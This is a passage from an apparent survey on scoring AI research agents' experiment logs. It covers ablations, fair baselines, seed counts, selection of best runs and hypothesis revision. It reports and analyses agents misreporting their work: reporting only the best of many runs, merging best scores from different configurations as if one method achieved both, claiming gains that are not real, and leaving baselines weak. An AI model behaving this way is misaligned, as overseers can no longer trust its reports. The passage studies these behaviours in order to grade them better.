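Every model did better on ablations than on baselines. This may be partly because the method description already lists the method's components, while the model has to find suitable baselines in the field's literature. Web search didn't reliably help, and GPT-5.2's ablation score fell to 2.93 with search.

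To check the judge, a human expert scored 60 of the plans with the same rubric. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Kappa was 0.80 for ablations, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.89, and 0.73 for baselines. These figures are probably too high, because the team kept revising the rubric and prompt until the judge agreed well enough with the expert. The judge, GPT-5.2, also scored its own plans along with the others.

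A bigger concern is that the paper's plan may not be the only good one. A model could propose an equally sound set of ablations and get a low mark because it differs from the paper's. A plan that improves on the paper's can get the top mark, but only if the judge recognises the improvement.

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) provides some evidence on how often this happens. It gives models a paper up to the end of its method section, asks for five ablations and counts how many match those in the full paper. Of 105 GPT-5.4 proposals examined more closely, 58 matched the paper's ablations and another seven were valuable but not in the paper. Counting only matches would miss those seven, or 11% of the 65 good proposals. That error is fairly small, but it would grow if stronger models proposed more good ablations that the paper didn't include.

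Abramovich and Chechik also show that authors' plans are often incomplete. They found that in 41 of 50 conference submissions whose reviewers had asked for further ablations, the authors added them. These submissions had known gaps, so the share for all papers is likely to be lower. Still, a model that proposed one of these ablations before the authors added it would have got no credit for a match.

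Experts don't fully reproduce each other's plans either. Ten PhD students in machine learning each planned ablations for one paper, and their average F1 score was 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. F1 combines the share of proposed ablations that match the paper's with the share of the paper's ablations that were proposed, and a perfect match scores 1. The students' higher average suggests that matching the paper measures some skill. But they may have fallen short of 1 partly because they reasonably disagreed about what to test, and a model shouldn't lose marks for that.

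A plan's match with the paper is most useful for comparing models over many papers, where these disagreements partly average out. It is a weak basis for failing a single plan. It also does not show whether the agent would carry out the plan, which a grader can only learn from the log.

### Systems that enforce single changes

Some agent systems require each ablation to change only one component, which makes the log easier to check. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for a better program and then tests why it works. One agent compares the winning program's code with the original's and proposes ablations for the differences. Another agent rejects proposals that change more than one thing. Each remaining ablation gets its own workspace, where an agent has instructions to "change ONLY the declared component". The system evaluates the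 result alongside the unmodified winner and the original program.

A grader can check that the declared component appears in the list of differences between the winner and the original, that the ablated code differs from the winner's only in that component, and that all three programs went through the same evaluation. If the ablated code contains an extra change, the agent ignored its instructions.

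A written instruction is weaker than a restriction in software. *ScienceClaw* (2026), which tests how research agents improve with experience, builds some restrictions into the program that runs the agents. For example, in one ablation the agent must follow a fixed workflow, and the program accepts edits only to a single block of code and its settings. A grader can then check the restriction once instead of looking for violations in every log.

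*NanoResearch* (2026) tells its agents to keep all versions of a method in the same code and switch components on and off with named options, because separate scripts can diverge unnoticed. If removing a component makes a model much smaller, a drop in accuracy might be due to the model's size, so the agent should add another version that controls for the number of parameters.

An ablation is also informative only if the program it starts from works correctly. *AblateCell* (2026), which tests models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes or drugs, reproduces the published results before removing components. Without this step, a grader couldn't tell whether a component was useless or the agent's copy of the model was broken. The system completed its workflow in 88.9% of cases and identified the components that mattered for performance with 93.3% accuracy, judged partly against earlier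 manual studies. A grader should also check that the ablations belong to the final version of the method. *ScientistTwo* replans its ablations whenever it replaces the method with an improved one.

Even with clean single changes, the ablation ratio can be too strict. Liu and colleagues also built a planning system called OptED, whose instructions require ablations to change one variable at a time. OptED has three components: separate planning stages, a loop in which the model uses tools and reads the results, and written rules of conduct. The team tested them by adding one after another to GPT-5.2 with web search:

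| | Total mark out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 16.77 |
| With separate stages | 18.51 |
| With the loop as well | 20.31 |
| With the rules as well | 20.47 |

Only the rules were removed individually from the complete system, so the ratio is 1/3. However, each row adds one component to the row above it, and together the rows account for the whole gain. The order could still matter. The rules added only 0.16 points when added last, but they might have added more before the loop was in place.

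### Fair baselines: who got more tuning

For a baseline, the grader compares the tuning trials, compute and data that each method received. The score is the smallest of the three ratios, with a maximum of 1:

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{trials}_b}{\text{trials}_n},\ \frac{\text{compute}_b}{\text{compute}_n},\ \frac{\text{data}_b}{\text{data}_n}\right)$$

where $b$ is the baseline and $n$ is the new method. Run A gets 0.1, because the baseline had one try and the new method had ten. Run B gets 1. The grader has to count the abandoned tries as well.

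The idea behind the ratio is common advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training agents by trial and error, says that researchers should tune a baseline with at least as much care and compute as the new method and state the budget they used. Similarly, *ScienceClaw* gives each rival method the same language model and as many rounds of self-improvement as its own method, and it does not tune any method on the test tasks.

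The grader first has to decide which comparisons the ratio applies to. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) separates "matched baselines", which are run under the same conditions as the paper's own system, from "contextual references", such as published leaderboard results. A report can reasonably quote a leaderboard score that it didn't reproduce, as long as its claim of improvement is based on the matched baselines.

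The ratio can be unfairly low for well-established methods. In one of Lange and colleagues' tasks, the agent has about 20 ideas to try for improving an optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's weights during training. One of the comparisons is with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, at settings that the team fixed before the search began. AdamW gets no tuning trials, so its score is 0. But its settings are common defaults that have worked well for many researchers on many problems, and the log doesn't include that earlier work.

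The same task starts from a published learned optimiser called ELO. ELO and each candidate get 1,800 seconds of training per run, so the compute ratio between them is 1 if the grader counts a single run. If the grader counts the whole search, there are about twenty candidates and only one version of ELO. The right count depends on the claim. One version of ELO is enough to show that the search found something better than ELO. To show that the agent's idea is better than ELO's, the agent should also spend about as much effort improving ELO.

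Giving each method the same number of trials can also be unfair. Ten trials may be plenty for a method with one setting but far too few for a method with six. The starting point also matters. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that Rodrigues and colleagues compared conventional hyperparameter search on tabular data with and without advice from a language model, on equal budgets. The advice added no measurable benefit once the conventional search started from the same default settings. The ratio of the two budgets would still have been 1 if the starting settings had differed, so it doesn't detect this kind of unfairness.

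### How much a stronger baseline can change

Weak baselines misled researchers long before agents ran experiments. Ellington and colleagues cite several cases. In one study, five large pretrained models of cells and two other deep-learning models all failed to beat simple baselines at predicting the effects of genetic changes. In another, single-layer linear models beat more complex Transformer models at long-term forecasting on nine datasets. In a third, which used 45 tabular datasets, older methods based on decision trees still beat neural networks on medium-sized data, even after extensive tuning. In a fourth, researchers managed to reproduce the results of seven neural recommendation systems, and simpler methods could often beat six of them.

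These comparisons took experts a lot of work. Ellington and colleagues tested whether an agent could do it instead. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which presented a deep-learning method. Claude Opus 5 had to write a baseline for each task as a single script that ran for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors, without pretrained models. The team measured how much of the published method's advantage the baseline recovered:

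$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{agent's baseline} - \text{trivial predictor}}{\text{published method} - \text{trivial predictor}}$$

A trivial predictor always gives the same answer or follows a fixed rule. If it scores 0.50, the published method scores 0.90, and the agent's baseline scores 0.88, then the baseline's strength is 0.95.

The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the agent's baseline matched or beat the published method. The agent doesn't seem to have relied much on the papers' text. In a separate test on nine tasks, the median strength was 0.88 with the text and 0.83 without it. It fell to 0.17 when the agent had no training data.

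There are some reasons for caution. Only 157 of the 180 attempts produced a valid result. All 36 papers had made their data public, so they may not be typical. The baselines also weren't always simple, since 47 scripts used a neural-network library. But the results show that an agent can often build a strong baseline quickly.

More effort may make the baselines even stronger. On another test with nine tasks, a single attempt had an average strength of 0.88, and extending its time limit from 30 to 150 minutes made no difference. The average rose to 0.90 with the best of five attempts, 0.92 with ten rounds of revision, and 0.96 with five hours of revision. None of these gains was statistically significant, and this is the same comparison in which some agents had access to the published scores. If the pattern is real, a grader can learn more from the number of attempts than from the number of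 hours.

None of this shows that agents tune baselines fairly when testing their own ideas. In the study by Ellington and colleagues, the baseline was the whole task, so the agent had no reason to neglect it. An agent trying to show that a new method works could make the method look better by leaving the baseline weak, as in Run A.

The study suggests a better check than the ratio, though. A grader could have a separate agent build a baseline for the same task and compare it with the one in the log. If the new baseline easily beats the logged one, the logged one was too weak, however many trials it had. This check would also be fairer to AdamW, because a baseline with default settings would pass if those settings were good enough. The grader would have to run new experiments, but in this study they took at most half an hour each on ordinary processors.

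### When an agent can leave an experiment out

A grader shouldn't take marks off for every missing control or ablation, because what the agent needs to run depends on what it claims:

| Claim | What the agent needs to run |
|---|---|
| The model reaches 71.5% | The model itself |
| The new method beats the old one by half a point | A fair baseline |
| The new schedule produces most of the gain | A fair baseline and a run without the schedule |
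| The filter and the schedule work only together | All four combinations |

If the report claims only that the complete method beats the baseline, it credits no individual component, so the ablation ratio is 0/0. The grader should leave the ratio out, as Shi and colleagues do when an agent has too few opportunities to show a skill.

Agents could abuse this by keeping their claims vague. An agent might write that a method "combines a data filter with a new schedule" and let readers assume that both help. Graders can guard against this by taking the list of components from the code, as Lange and colleagues' system does when it plans ablations. If the code contains a change that the agent never tested separately, the agent should say so in its report.

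A small budget can also justify leaving out an ablation, since an underpowered one may be worse than none. In the four-cell example, the filter adds 0.1 points, while chance variation between seeds has a standard deviation of 0.4. With ten seeds for each combination, the standard error of a difference is about 0.18 points. The schedule's effect of 0.4 would be just over twice that, but the filter's effect would be too small to distinguish from chance. The agent would need about 128 seeds in each of the two groups compared to measure the filter's effect as twice its standard error. With compute for only forty training runs, a sensible agent would test the schedule and make no separate claim about the filter.

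Lange and colleagues instruct agents in the optimiser task to use the smallest design that answers the question and to add comparisons only for a specific scientific purpose. An agent that follows these instructions will run fewer experiments than one that tests everything it can think of, so a grader who simply counted controls and ablations would give it a lower score for following them.

Leaving out a fair baseline is harder to excuse than leaving out ablations. An agent with little compute can skip the ablations, drop its claims about individual components, and still report that the new method works better. But if it doesn't have enough compute to tune the baseline, it has no good evidence that the new method works better. It could tune both methods less, which keeps the comparison fair but makes the result less certain. Otherwise it should report the new method's accuracy without calling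 it an improvement.

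## Scoring repeated seeds and the choice of which run to report

Even when both methods are tuned equally, luck can decide which one scores higher. In the running example, scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the claimed gain is only 0.5. A grader therefore has to check how many times the agent ran each method and how it chose which result to report.

### How many seeds a small gain needs

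Suppose each method has $n$ seeds and its results have a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $s = 0.4$, this gives:

| Seeds per method | Standard error | Chance that a true gain of 0.5 looks like a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.3% |

With one seed per method, the typical error is larger than the gain. A method with no effect would still appear to gain at least half a point in 19% of such comparisons, so one run per method can't support the claim.

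Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the 5% significance level. The number of seeds per method is then about

$$\frac{15.7\,s^2}{\text{gain}^2}$$

where 15.7 is $2(1.96 + 0.84)^2$. The 1.96 is the cutoff for significance, and the 0.84 provides the 80%. For the half-point gain, the answer is about ten, which is what Run B used. Three seeds would detect the gain only about a third of the time. For the data filter's 0.1-point effect, 128 seeds would give only about an even chance of detection, and 80% power would take about 250.

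The formula treats $s$ as known, but an agent usually has to estimate it. If the standard deviation across three seeds is 0.4, the 95% confidence interval for $s$ runs from about 0.2 to 2.5. With the same estimate from ten seeds, it runs from about 0.3 to 0.7.

The problem is common in work on agents. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, evaluated 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each and found a median standard deviation of 1.2%. It puts the field's typical improvement at 1 to 3%. By the formula above, detecting a 3% gain takes about three seeds per method, but detecting a 1% gain takes 23. In one of the paper's experiments, a truncation ratio of 0.95 did best on two seeds, but on the third it scored 2.2% below a ratio of 0.92.

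A single seed can also make a working method look useless. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, reports two of its own earlier over-claims. One relied on a score of 0 out of 14, which more seeds showed to be the low end of a wide spread.

### How much picking the best run adds

Run A's agent tried the new method ten times and reported the best result. If $k$ results come from the same normal distribution with mean $\mu$, the expected value of the best one is

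$$\mu + s\,c_k$$

where $c_k$ depends only on the number of draws:

| Draws | $c_k$ | Expected lead of the best over the mean, with $s = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 points |

With ten draws, this lead alone is larger than Run A's reported gain. If the new method did nothing, Run A's procedure would still produce a gain of half a point or more about 60% of the time. Extra seeds make the problem worse if the agent keeps only the best one. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method with erratic results also has a higher expected maximum than a steady method with the same average.

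If the ten tries differ in their settings as well as their seeds, some of the winner's lead may be real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard statistical model to work out how much. If the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $e$, the real share of the winner's lead over the other candidates' average is, in expectation,

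$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + e^2}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.2 points and $e$ is 0.4, the winner will lead the average by about 0.69 points, but only a fifth of that lead, or 0.14 points, will be real.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a language model rewrote its own instructions and kept rewrites that scored better on a small set of test items. The noise came from the choice of items rather than training seeds, but selection inflates the winner's score in the same way. With 16 items, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. In a pre-registered study, the final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out items when there were 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256.

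The usual remedy is to choose the best configuration, rerun it under new seeds and report only the new results. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) builds this into a system that develops spacecraft control policies. After the search, the system reruns the top few configurations under new seeds and reports the average of those runs. A grader can check that the seeds are new and that the reported average matches the runs.

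*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-navigation system that runs each experiment under one seed and adds two more only if the first result looks promising. This saves compute, but it biases the average over all three runs upwards, because only experiments with a good first result get the other two. In the running example, the bias is about 0.1 points if the method has no effect and the agent continues only when the first run beats a known baseline. Averaging only the two later runs avoids this bias.

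### Finding selection in a log

Run A's report leaves out nine of the ten tries, but the log might list all ten scores as 70.3, 70.5, 70.6, 70.8, 70.9, 70.9, 71.0, 71.2, 71.3 and 71.5. The new method's average is then 70.9, slightly below the score of the single baseline run. A program could find this by grouping runs with the same configuration and comparing the reported figure with each group's average and maximum.

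A grader who counts launches can mistake one interrupted training run for several seeds. Some runs in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, stopped and resumed. The paper counts the segments of such a run as one run because they continue from the same saved model.

Failed runs cause a similar problem, because an agent could replace a bad seed with a retry and not report it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes checking a claim by The AI Scientist v2 for this. An automated audit couldn't verify the claim because its input lacked the final results for two seeds. A human then found the results in a fuller record and confirmed that no retry had replaced the first seed. In another case, the fuller record supported the reported percentage but showed only one run of the control, so the comparison wasn't a paired experiment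 with three seeds.

An agent can also combine the best scores from different runs. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on tasks from five published machine-learning papers. In a task on matching images with text, one agent reported 79.0% for finding text from an image and 79.26% for finding an image from text, as if one method had achieved both. The scores came from two configurations, each of which scored 0.1% in the other direction.

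Sometimes the selection happens outside the log. A GPT-5 agent attempted each ResearchGym task three times. Its average score was 39% of the published solution's, but the average of its best attempts was 76%. A grader who saw only the best attempt at each task would overestimate the agent's usual performance, even if every log showed no sign of misreporting. The grader needs the logs of all the attempts.

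### Claimed and real improvements

Shi and colleagues, whose method builds an event graph from the log, compared what agents wrote about their experiments with the logged results. The comparison covers 310 experiments from the nanoGPT speedrun, in which agents try to beat the record for training a small language model quickly, and 150 from Chip-Bench, in which they improve a hardware design. They counted an improvement as real if the result beat the run's best so far.

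| The agent's reading of the result | Real improvements, speedrun | Real improvements, Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

On the speedrun, the agents' verdicts were somewhat informative, since a claimed improvement was far more likely to be real than a result they dismissed. On Chip-Bench, a claimed improvement was no more likely to be real than a result the agent hadn't judged. Shi and colleagues attribute the speedrun figure to noise, because rerunning the same configuration changes the loss (the model's prediction error) more than most changes to the configuration do.

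The agents also acted on these verdicts. On the speedrun, later experiments modified or extended 91% of the claimed improvements, compared with 20% of the results that agents read as no improvement. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a claimed improvement that wasn't real.

The 16% and 29% describe smaller groups than the totals of 310 and 150, which include all three rows of the table. The experiments also come from a small number of runs. In a related analysis, Shi and colleagues had logged results from only six speedrun runs and ten Chip-Bench runs. A language model identified the agents' verdicts and may have misidentified some.

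The definition of "real" is also noisy, because the best result so far depends partly on luck. Suppose an agent has run an old configuration ten times, with the same chance variation as in the running example, and then tries a new one that is truly half a point better. A single run of the new configuration would beat the best of the old runs only about 40% of the time, so if the agent correctly called it an improvement, the comparison would usually count the claim as false. An eleventh run of the old configuration, meanwhile, would have a 1 in 11 chance of setting a new best and counting as real. Some agents may also have meant only that a result beat the baseline. The 16% and 29% therefore measure how often claimed wins set a new best in the log, not how often they would hold up under repetition.

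Building on false wins may also do less damage than one would expect from the 60% figure. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, including one that picked a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably beat keeping whatever scored better, at least by the end of a whole run. But scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. If the same holds for training experiments, graders should care more about repetition behind the final claim than behind each step of the search.

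### Matching repetition to the claim

Advice on seeds often names a fixed number. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement claims, recommends at least three training seeds and reports that the third seed changed the finding in one of its own experiments. Three is a sensible minimum but a poor basis for scoring, because the number of seeds needed depends on the size of the gain. In the running example, three seeds are too few for a half-point gain and more than necessary for a five-point gain.

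A grader could instead divide the number of seeds by the number that the claim needs:

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{n\,g^2}{15.7\,s^2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the size of the claimed gain. Like the formulas for controls, ablations and baselines, this is an illustration and not a published score. With $s = 0.4$, three seeds per method would earn:

| Claimed gain | Seeds needed per method | Score with three seeds |
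|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 points | 10 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 points | 40 | 0.07 |

If the two methods have different numbers of seeds, $n$ should be their harmonic mean, $2/(1/n_b + 1/n_m)$, where $b$ is the baseline and $m$ is the new method. Run A has one baseline run and ten tries of the new method, so $n$ is about 1.8 and its score is 0.18, compared with 1 for Run B.

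The grader should correct for selection before using this formula. If the reported figure is the best of several runs, the grader should replace it with the average of all of them, or of fresh runs if the agent made any. With the ten results listed above, Run A's gain becomes a loss of 0.1 points, leaving no improvement to score. A rubric could reasonably make this a blocker.

If the grader sets $g$ to the measured gain, a lucky result makes the claim look easier to establish. It would be better to use the smallest gain the agent said in advance it was looking for, or a value that the task's author sets. The grader should estimate $s$ from repeated runs in the log or from new runs of the baseline, so that an agent can't raise its score by understating the noise.

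The formula gives credit for a small gain that the agent has measured well, but some published checks don't. Jain and Linares accept an improvement only if it is at least twice the standard deviation of the baseline's individual runs. Run B's gain is 1.25 standard deviations, so it would fail no matter how many seeds the agent ran. The threshold works for large effects, such as the gain of about 15 standard deviations in one of their spacecraft problems. But it tests whether a gain is large compared with the noise, and the claim in Run B is only that a small gain exists.

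Running several seeds also doesn't capture every kind of variation. Ning and colleagues had agents write several programs from the same description of an idea, for tabular classification tasks. Between 69% and 83% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy under all three seeds. Yet accuracy across programs that faithfully implemented the same idea had a standard deviation of about one point.

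They then selected the best program and compared it with fresh implementations of the same idea. Under two ways of running the agent, the selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 points on average, while the fresh ones beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks accounted for much of the gap, which was only about 0.03 points on the median task. Still, grading should distinguish claims about code from claims about ideas. An agent needs enough seeds to claim that its code works better, though extra seeds add no information if they don't change the result. To claim that its idea works better, it should also implement the idea more than once.

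### How often agents repeat seeds

There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often agents repeat seeds without being told to. The closest figure comes from a survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), which found that 38% of 24 AI-scientist systems had released their seeds or execution traces. This figure only measures disclosure, since a system could repeat every experiment and release nothing, or run each experiment once and release the trace.

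Zhang and colleagues required their agents to follow the staged procedure with up to three seeds, so the logs can't show what the agents would have done without that instruction. Even under this procedure, four of the five starting baselines had only one seed. *The Open-Endedness Bench* has published the converted logs of its scored runs, which would be a good place to start counting.

Human practice isn't a demanding standard. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) examined earlier work on reducing false alarms in factory inspection, and none of the four papers it cites on this point reported results from multiple runs.

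### When repetition costs too much

Three runs cost about three times as much as one, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, and ten runs of a large model may be out of the question. An agent can often get more information from the runs it can afford by using the same seed and data order for both methods. If the paired results have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference becomes

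$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five pairs are as informative as ten unpaired runs of each method.

But the same seed number doesn't guarantee that runs share the same random choices. In a case from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a change in how the code ran its jobs altered the random numbers under the same seed. The agent noticed this during a review, restored the separate seed for each problem and reran the experiment. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) warns that common machine-learning software can give different results under a fixed seed. A grader should therefore give credit for pairing only if the results in the log rise and fall together.

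An agent can also repeat the experiment on small models and run the large one once, which is similar to Xin's approach. The repeated runs give an estimate of the noise, but it may be wrong for the large model. Alternatively, the agent can train one model at each of several sizes and fit a curve through the results, so that no conclusion depends on a single run. *SERA* found that its results followed such a curve with an average prediction error of 0.4%. Fitting a curve works only if performance changes smoothly with size.

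Run A's agent could also have divided its eleven training runs differently, trying five versions of the new method once each, then running the best version and the baseline under three fresh seeds each. This would remove the bias in the reported gain from picking the best run. However, the gain's standard error would be 0.33 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only a gain of about 0.9 points or more. The agent could report a half-point gain as a reason for further testing, but not as an established improvement.

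If even that takes too much compute, the agent can make a smaller claim. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* states that each of its main results comes from a single training run, and reports two seeds per setting in some additional experiments. An agent could likewise report one run of each method without claiming an improvement, and a grader shouldn't then take marks off for missing seeds.

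## Scoring whether agents revise hypotheses when evidence goes against them

If an agent runs an experiment with enough seeds, it can learn that an idea it believed in doesn't work. Its response is hard to score because a grader has to connect the idea, a result that counts against it, and a later change in the agent's approach. Many logs contain only one or two of these.

### What the log has to show

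Suppose Run B's agent predicts, before any training, that the data filter will add at least half a point. With ten seeds on each side, it measures a gain of 0.1 points with a standard error of about 0.18, so the prediction is probably wrong. The log could continue in several ways:

| Response | What the log shows next |
|---|---|
| Repair | The agent finds that the filter also removes rare but correct examples, exempts them and retrains |
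| Explained rejection | The agent notes that the filter removed only 1% of the data, too little to matter, and drops it |
| Silent abandonment | Later experiments have no filter, and the agent never mentions it again |
| No response | The report still credits the filter with half a point |
| Change for no evidential reason | The agent drops the filter before the runs finish and starts on something else |

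The revision measure of Shi and colleagues gives credit for both repair and explained rejection, and both deserve it. It gives none for silent abandonment, which is debatable, because an agent that stops using a failed filter may well have responded to the evidence. But a grader can't tell whether it did or just moved on to the next item on a list, and without a note in the log the agent may try the same filter again later.

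Changes made without evidence can be hard to spot because each step may look reasonable. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a proposal for keeping long-running agents on track, gives the example of an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of language-model reasoning and gradually ends up working on prompt-engineering benchmarks. The paper contrasts this drift with an agent changing its question because the evidence showed that the question made no sense.

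Repeating the experiment can also be a sensible response, since a true half-point gain looks like a loss 19% of the time when each method is run with one seed.

Even a change that comes straight after a bad result may have nothing to do with it. An agent that works through a list of settings changes something after every run, good or bad. A grader can check for this with another simple formula, which again is only an illustration:

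$$\text{share of favourable results built on} - \text{share of unfavourable results built on}$$

In Shi and colleagues' data from the nanoGPT speedrun, the shares were 91% and 20%, a difference of 71 points. On Chip-Bench they were 52% and 60%, so the agents' own verdicts seem to have had little influence on what they tried next. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an experiment that repairs a failed idea also counts as building on it.

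### Hypothesis first or experiment first

A grader who demanded a hypothesis before every experiment would penalise a legitimate way of working. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, Klahr and Dunbar (1988) taught 20 adults to use a programmable device and then asked them to discover how an unfamiliar function worked. Some participants searched their memories for possible rules and tested them, while others ran experiments and generalised from the results. Klahr and Dunbar described discovery as a search through a space of hypotheses and a space of experiments, in which progress in either guides the search in the other.

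In a companion report, *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, Dunbar and Klahr (1988) call the two groups theorists and experimenters. The device was a toy robot tank. Both approaches usually succeeded, since 95% of the adults worked out the rule. In a second study, ten adults first listed every hypothesis they could think of. Those who hadn't thought of the correct rule found it only by generalising from experiments.

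The report also describes 22 children who tried the same task. Only two found the rule, but 14 were certain they had. The children kept their general picture of how the function worked and didn't check whether new hypotheses fitted earlier results.

The children's mistakes are useful for grading agents. Evidence against an idea may already be in the log when the agent first states it, so a grader should check the runs before that point as well as those after it. An agent that proposes a rule after ten runs should check it against those ten. It should then test the rule on a new run, because a rule made to fit old results will usually agree with them.

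An agent may also revise something other than its hypothesis. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two further spaces, one of ways to represent the data and one of experimental paradigms. When evidence contradicts its hypothesis, an agent might replace a poor measure of accuracy. That can be sound, or it can be a way to rescue a failed idea, so the grader needs to see the agent's reason.

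### The April 2026 study

Ríos-García and colleagues conducted the largest study of revision by agents, with more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Four domains mostly require the agent to carry out a known procedure: molecular simulation, building surfaces for catalysis research, machine-learning prediction and atomic force microscopy. Three others require it to infer something hidden, such as a molecule's structure from its spectra, the ions in a solution or the layout of a circuit. The eighth, planning chemical syntheses, falls in between. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two *scaffolds*, the software that connects a model to its tools.

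The figures on reasoning come from a much smaller sample of 626 runs. All of these used a scaffold called ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning alongside its tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the parts of each run:

- *hypothesis*: a claim or best guess that the agent could revise
- *test*: an action that seeks new information
- *evidence*: the output that came back from a tool
- *judgment*: an interpretation that goes beyond the raw output
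- *update*: the replacement of one hypothesis by a revised one
- *commitment*: settling on an answer without full support and refusing to revise it

It then added links between the labelled parts, such as "tests", "informs" and "contradicts". An update is also a link, from the old hypothesis to the new one. A program searched the graphs for predefined patterns and counted the runs that contained each one.

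| Pattern | Definition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed belief | No hypothesis changes during the run | 71% |
| Ignored evidence | The agent collects a result and never uses it | 68% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis has no link to a test | 53% |
| Refutation-driven revision | Evidence leads the agent to a new hypothesis | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

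In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule and failed to revise its hypothesis that it was an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of the ester showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically, and that better scaffolds alone won't fix this. In their statistical model of task success, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%. They also say the poor reasoning patterns persist across scaffolds, but the labelled runs all used ReAct, so they can't show this.

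A separate experiment gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the labels. The team inserted steps from failed runs into an agent's history and let it continue. When the agent inherited nearly all of a failed run, its success rate fell to 12% or less in the spectroscopy and ion-identification tasks, but stayed at 40% or more in machine-learning prediction. This suggests that agents often stick with inherited mistakes when the task requires inference. In the ion task, though, the replayed steps may also have used up part of a limited sample.

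Three experts reviewed 25 of the runs to validate the labels. They agreed with the labelling model on 95.7% of items and with one another on 92.6%. But they marked nearly everything as correct, and reviewers who do that will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.067. The team prefers a variant that allows for such lopsided verdicts and comes to 0.853, but with two possible verdicts that variant only rescales the raw agreement. The reviewers also differed in strictness, with one accepting 99.8% of the links and another 87.1%.

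Checking the existing labels also does little to detect links the labelling model left out, and the model was told to omit a link if it was uncertain. A result with no link to later reasoning counts as ignored. In the paper's example, a tool returned 20 candidate molecules, including the right one, and the labelling model found no link from this list to any later reasoning. But three messages later the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list and would focus on one type of molecule, so it doesn't seem to have ignored the list, although it used it badly.

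All three models are also old by late 2026. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest rate of refutation-driven revision, is older than the Claude models that Shi and colleagues scored.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The 68% is the share of runs with at least one ignored result, and every tool output counts as a result, even a list of files. Suppose an agent uses 95% of its tool outputs, and whether it uses one doesn't depend on the others. The chance that a run with 22 outputs contains at least one ignored result is

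$$1 - 0.95^{22} \approx 0.68$$

Agents could therefore use almost all their evidence and still produce the headline figure. The figure also penalises agents that collect more evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to make more tool calls than the other models, ignored at least one result in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The 26% has a different problem, because its denominator includes runs in which nothing contradicts the agent's ideas, so the agent has no refutation to respond to. Two later papers mistakenly treat this share of runs as a share of refutations. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* reports that agents revised their beliefs after refutation in about a quarter of "cases", and *EvoSCM* (2026), a paper on agents that revise causal models, says that "refutation rarely triggers genuine updates".

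The published figures allow a rough correction because the study also includes a pattern in which the agent neither repairs a contradiction nor offers an alternative.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a refutation-driven revision | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Runs with an unrepaired contradiction | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Share with a revision, among runs with either pattern | 64–100% | 47–88% | 62–100% |

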